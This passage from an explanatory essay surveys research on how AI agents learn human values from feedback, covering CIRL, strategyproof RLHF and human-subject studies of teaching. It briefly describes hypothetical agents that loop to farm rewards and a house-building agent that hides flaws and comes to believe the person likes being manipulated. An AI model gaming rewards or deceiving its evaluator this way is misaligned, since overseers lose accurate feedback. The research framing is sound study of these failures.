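The agent should always believe the evaluator if her beliefs are right. If the agent's beliefs are right, it loses 0.17 by trusting an exaggerator but only 0.07 by doubting an honest evaluator. If it must either trust or doubt her, it should then trust her only if it thinks the probability that she is honest is at least about 72 per cent. So Milli and Dragan's theorem supports taking people literally when the players agree about the world, but it can't settle whether to do so when they disagree.

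### Guessing what the agent believes

A teacher also needs to know what the agent has already learned. In the standard game she can calculate the agent's belief, and Fisac and colleagues assume that she can either calculate it or infer it from the agent's actions. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues do not assume that she knows the agent's belief.

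The evaluator keeps a separate estimate of the agent's belief, using particle filtering. She starts with 100 guesses about what the agent believes. After each step, she works out how the latest actions would have changed each guess. She then gives more weight to the guesses that best predict what the agent did, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to those weights. She chooses her actions, with some noise, as if her estimate were correct.

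To interpret those actions, the agent needs to know her estimate, which it can't see. Li and colleagues therefore let the agent use its own belief in place of her estimate, "assuming eventual convergence" between the two. This brings back the assumption they set out to remove, because the agent chooses its actions and updates its beliefs as though the evaluator knew what it believes.

The substitution could mislead the agent before the two converge. Suppose the woman wants soup and wrongly thinks the robot already knows this. She sees no need to signal and starts on the bread, which goes into both soup and sandwiches. The robot assumes she knows it is unsure, so it expects her to reach for the tomatoes if she wants soup. It takes the bread as a sign that she wants a sandwich.

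Li and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulated cooking and grid games, repeating each experiment ten times. In the cooking game, their agent became the most confident of the evaluator's true preference, and it earned the highest average reward in the larger versions, with eight or ten recipes. But the simulated evaluator took the agent's actions into account only when the method under test had a value function that did so. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a more helpful evaluator.

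They also varied her reliability, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, her estimate and the agent's belief did not settle within 500 steps. At higher values the two converged, after about 260 steps for $\beta = 1$, 140 for $\beta = 5$ and 80 for $\beta = 10$. Yet the agent ended up less confident of her true preference at $\beta = 10$ than at $\beta = 5$. Even if she knows exactly what the agent believes, its belief about her may be wrong.

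### Assuming an optimal human after evidence against it

All these agents use some model of the evaluator to interpret what she does. According to a forum critique of CIRL, an agent can fail to learn the right utility function if it keeps interpreting her as an optimal player when its own predictions show that she isn't one. Random errors and slight biases need not cause this failure, but other kinds of irrationality can.

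The main example involves circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The agent decides which options to offer, and offering all three costs 1. It thinks these two utility functions are equally likely:

| Utility function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
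| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that assumes she will pick the best option expects 10 from offering B and C, 9 from offering all three, and 7.5 from any other pair. It offers B and C, she picks B, and it concludes that $\theta_0$ is true. If it had offered all three, she would have picked C half the time, and it would have concluded that $\theta_1$ was true. Even if the agent knew these frequencies in advance, it treats her choice as evidence of what an optimal person would want, so its conclusion depends on which options it offered.

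Allowing for noise doesn't solve this problem. In the model that Fisac and colleagues use, a person picks A over B more than half the time only if A is worth more to her. Circular choices would require A to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which no set of values allows.

Such choices can still have a simple cause. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) proposes testing value-learning methods on simple models of irrational people, to find those that work for an ideal agent but fail for a more realistic one. For instance, a person might have three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and choose between any two options by majority vote among them. She would then pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two votes to one.

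The same forum critique gives two more examples. In one, a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint. An optimal player would solve it unaided, so when she gives up, the agent concludes that she never wanted to solve it. If giving hints has any downside, the agent never gives her one. In the other, an agent builds houses and can hide their flaws. A real person doesn't notice the hidden flaws and approves the house. Because an optimal player would reject a flawed house however well the agent hid the flaws, the agent gradually comes to believe that she likes being manipulated.

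An agent that interpreted the person's choices correctly would avoid the mistake about B and C. If she would pick B over C under either utility function, her choice is no evidence about which is true, and the agent should remain uncertain. But to know this, the agent needs to know what she would have chosen if her values had been different. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't learn that from her behaviour alone.

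## How people give feedback when they know an agent learns from it

An agent that only watches a person can't tell how her behaviour depends on her values. An experimenter can study this by giving people a goal and seeing how they convey it, or by telling only some of them that a machine is learning from their choices. Such experiments test the case for honest reporting, which works only if people report honestly or the agent knows how they depart from honesty.

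### Rewards that mean "correct"

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to reach a house without walking through the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid, and the four tiles at the bottom right were garden. The dog started at the bottom left, and the correct route was up twice and then right twice. After each step, the participant gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats).

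What the dog learns depends on how it treats the feedback. If it takes feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants, a teacher can give 0.5 points for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one, and the dog will soon learn the route. But a dog that tries to maximize its total reward will find a loop. It goes up, up and right, which gains 1.5 points. It then goes down through the garden, which loses 1 point, and left to where it started, which gains 0.5 because leaving the garden is correct. It gains 1 point on every lap, so it has no reason to go home.

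In the first experiment, 39 people rated each of the 24 possible steps. Their feedback for this loop added up to 1.20 on average, and 36 of them gave at least one loop a net reward, even by their own estimates of how much praise makes up for a scolding. The result was almost the same for 80 other people who could give only physical rewards and punishments, or only verbal ones.

People didn't all mean the same thing by a reward. Fifteen of the 39 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. An agent that expected rewards only for correct steps would misunderstand the second group.

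Ho and colleagues then had people train programs that actually learned from the feedback. Three versions, each with 180 participants, presented the learner as a dog or a four-year-old boy. Participants could teach every kind of program to stay on the path, but they were much better at teaching a program to finish the task if it treated feedback as evidence. When a program collected rewards by going in circles, people didn't cut those rewards, although they believed that their bonus depended on its final performance. In two of the three versions, they even gave slightly more to some of the programs that were doing this. Simulated teachers that saved their rewards for arriving at the house could train every kind of program, so a better policy was available.

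These people were teaching, but with the reward-collecting programs they were also making a clear error. Their feedback wasn't a best response to that kind of learner, even after ten rounds of watching it fail. In a separate experiment, 41 people trained a dog whose improvement followed a script. Their rewards for steps along the path fell as the dog improved, but were still positive after seven perfect days.

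The teachers in these experiments weren't lying, but their rewards didn't match their utility, which is a problem for the advice to report utility honestly. A teacher who gives 0.5 for a step toward the house doesn't value the step itself. The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* treats each reward as the evaluator's judgment of how good events have been, so it could conclude that she values the dog walking in circles.

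### Turning down money to make an AI fair

Everyone in the dog experiments knew that they were teaching. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) compared people who knew they were teaching with people who didn't. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6.

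The first experiment included 213 people. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and this group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. The test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. A second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who would never meet the AI they were training. Both training groups rejected more low offers than people who weren't training an AI, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers detected no difference between those who trained the AI for themselves and those who trained it for strangers.

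Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers also invited people back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept rejecting low offers. The standard CIRL game cannot represent this effect, because it assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed while the agent learns about it. If training an agent gives a person new habits, a model of how she behaved beforehand will be out of date, and her values may have changed too.

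This is steering, since people changed their choices to make the AI behave as they wanted. Whether it misleads the AI depends on the AI's job. If the AI will make offers to people, the rejections correctly show that people want fair offers. If the AI will instead accept or reject offers on their behalf, the rejections mislead it, and it will turn down money that they would otherwise have taken.

The steering doesn't seem to be a calculated attempt to earn more. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make later. Someone who cared only about money would accept low offers, which pays now and also trains the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected them anyway. The researchers think people were following an intuition about fairness, which is an error only if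 they wanted nothing but money.

Participants sacrificed little money, at least in the 2023 experiments. Rejecting $3 cost a participant 15 cents if the researchers chose that round for payment, and they chose one round in 24, so the average cost was less than a cent. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what their choices would teach it.

### Listeners who play along with the algorithm

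Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test how people behave when they are told how an algorithm learns from them. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

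People who thought the algorithm was tracking likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it was tracking listening time. The first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing new, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and make 3.0 more quick skips.

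The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, but the people who read them still used the buttons less. This makes it less likely that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. They seem to have already believed that likes matter, and to have made less effort when they heard that something else mattered more.

Most of this looks like teaching. An evaluator who understood the agent would give more feedback, in the form the agent uses. However, the experiment counted likes without checking whether they were sincere, and a survey afterwards suggests that some weren't. About 47 per cent of participants described adapting their behaviour to the algorithms they use in everyday life, and 28 per cent said they didn't. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely between runs.

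One study participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk music in general. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," the participant explained. The thumbs-up misrepresented their opinion of the song but gave the algorithm accurate information about their taste. Other people avoid liking songs they enjoy because they expect the algorithm to overreact and play them nothing else. In both cases, people are steering a crude learner toward what they want. Another participant likes things at random to stay unpredictable, which can only make the algorithm's model worse.

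Cen and colleagues didn't test whether any of this gets people better recommendations. They do warn that if a platform tries a new algorithm and likes go up, people may be enjoying the songs more, or they may be working harder to correct the algorithm.

### Several people, one agent

A person who is an agent's only evaluator has a reason to exaggerate her feedback if the agent's beliefs differ from hers or if it learns crudely. When several people share an agent, they can have a reason to exaggerate even if they all agree about the facts and the agent learns perfectly.

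Suppose the woman has two housemates and the robot buys one brand of coffee for all three. Switching to the new brand is worth 3 to her and −2 to each of the others. The total is −1, so a robot that adds up honest reports keeps the usual brand. If she reports 5 instead, the total becomes 1 and the robot switches, which benefits her but leaves the household worse off overall. Her housemates can exaggerate too. If reports must fall between −10 and 10 and everyone reports an extreme, the robot learns only how many people prefer each brand. It would then keep the usual brand even if switching were really worth 5 to her, which would make switching best overall.

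*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system fits a reward function to their choices. A person who only picks between two options can still exaggerate her preference by picking one more consistently than the strength of her preference warrants. The usual model is again the exponential rule, which predicts that someone who values one option 0.4 more than the other will pick it about 60 per cent of the time. If she picks it 95 per cent of the time, the system infers a difference of about 2.9.

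A training method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $D_i$ for the honest answers of person $i$, $\tilde D_i$ for any dishonest ones, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's answers, and $J_i(\pi)$ for the value to person $i$ of the agent's policy $\pi$. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[J_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))] \ge \mathbb{E}\,[J_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))].$$

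This condition is stronger than mutual optimality, which would only require honesty to be the best response to what the others actually do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining people's preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. The agent then moves toward a policy that everyone else dislikes.

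The paper's main negative result is that with $k$ people, any method that prevents this entirely (a strategyproof method) must in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The proof turns each training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. By that theorem, a strategyproof rule either always follows one particular voter or always chooses between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can do badly, however much data they have. Suppose that the robot always follows the woman, and that one brand is worth 1 to her and nothing to her two housemates, while another is worth 0.99 to all three. The robot buys the first, for an average of 0.33 instead of 0.99. A rule limited to two options does badly when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

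When $k$ is 1, the bound is 1 and honesty need not cause any loss. This fits the earlier proof that a lone evaluator who shares the agent's prior can't gain by lying if reporting is free. The loss in this setting comes from people wanting different things.

The paper's own method allows a small incentive to lie in order to get a better result. It estimates each person's reward function separately, using cautious estimates where there is little data, and takes the median of each weight. A median is hard to manipulate. In the coffee example, the median stays at −2 however large a number the woman reports. But it also stays at −2 when the new brand is really worth 5 to her, so the robot again misses the better choice.

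The guarantees for this method need extra assumptions, in particular that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. If there are $d$ features and each person makes $n$ comparisons, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The group's loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. A larger group reduces the first term but increases the second. To stop the second term from growing when the group doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons.

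Other researchers have proposed paying people in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

### Planning around a fixed model of the person

A designer can also model how people really behave, without assuming equilibrium or honesty, and train an agent to respond well to that model. *AssistanceZero* does this on a much larger scale than earlier work on assistance games, which mostly used small grids and around ten or fewer possible values of $\theta$. Its assistant helps someone build in the video game Minecraft, where there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a user study, people finished their buildings in significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help.

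The assistant needs only a true belief about how the person acts, and the user study suggests that its belief was accurate enough for this task. But building is a favourable case, because every block a person places is evidence about the goal, and someone who wants a house has little reason to mislead an assistant that shares that goal.

A fixed model of human behaviour is riskier when people adapt to the agent. In the music experiment, one sentence about the algorithm changed how people used the buttons. Users who discover that an assistant finishes whatever they start may start things just to show it what to do. A model that treats those actions as ordinary building would be wrong. The designer could fit a new model to the new behaviour and retrain the assistant, but people might then adapt again.

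### What she thought she was rating

People also give misleading feedback when they are wrong about what the agent did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), the source of the earlier example about the robot hand and the ball, proposes that the agent interpret feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed had happened.

A simple version of the idea works as follows. Let $x$ be what the agent did and what she saw of it, and let $\omega$ stand for the possible outcomes that she cares about. If $b(\omega \mid x)$ is the probability she gives to each outcome and $r(\omega)$ is its value to her, an honest rating is

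$$F(x) = \sum_\omega b(\omega \mid x)\, r(\omega).$$

The agent sees $F$, has a model of $b$, and solves for $r$.

Suppose the woman values a cup made from fresh beans at 9 and a cup made from stale beans at 1, but can't taste the difference on a given morning. When the robot uses the new bag, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the beans are fresh, so she rates the coffee 8.2. When it uses the old bag, she puts the chance at 30 per cent and rates the coffee 3.4. In fact, the robot has refilled the old bag, and both cups were fresh. If it ignored her beliefs, it would wonder why she rated the same coffee so differently. If it knows them, it can write $f$ for the value of fresh coffee and $s$ for the value of stale coffee, and solve

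$$0.9f + 0.1s = 8.2, \qquad 0.3f + 0.7s = 3.4,$$

which gives the correct values of 9 and 1. The model of her beliefs doesn't have to be perfect. If the robot thought that she gave the old bag a 50 per cent chance, it would get 9.4 and −2.6, which are wrong but in the right order.

Sometimes a perfect model isn't enough. Suppose that the bags look identical and she always thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the beans are fresh. She then rates every cup 5.8. Values of 9 for fresh and 1 for stale fit this, but so do 1 for fresh and 13 for stale. However many cups she rates, the robot can't tell whether she prefers her coffee fresh. In general, it can't distinguish $r$ from another set of values $r'$ if

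$$\sum_\omega b(\omega \mid x)\,[\,r(\omega) - r'(\omega)\,] = 0$$

for everything that she rates. This is harmless if the robot knows no more than she does about which bag is fresh, because both sets of values then recommend the same choices. It matters when the robot knows which beans are fresh and has to decide which to use.

Lang and Forré also offer a preliminary idea for doing without an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest adapting a large AI model to mimic her and using its internal representations in place of her beliefs.

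Such a model would also have to include what she believes about the agent's learning. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to the Blink-182 song knew what was playing, so an agent that correctly modelled only their beliefs about the song would conclude that they loved it.
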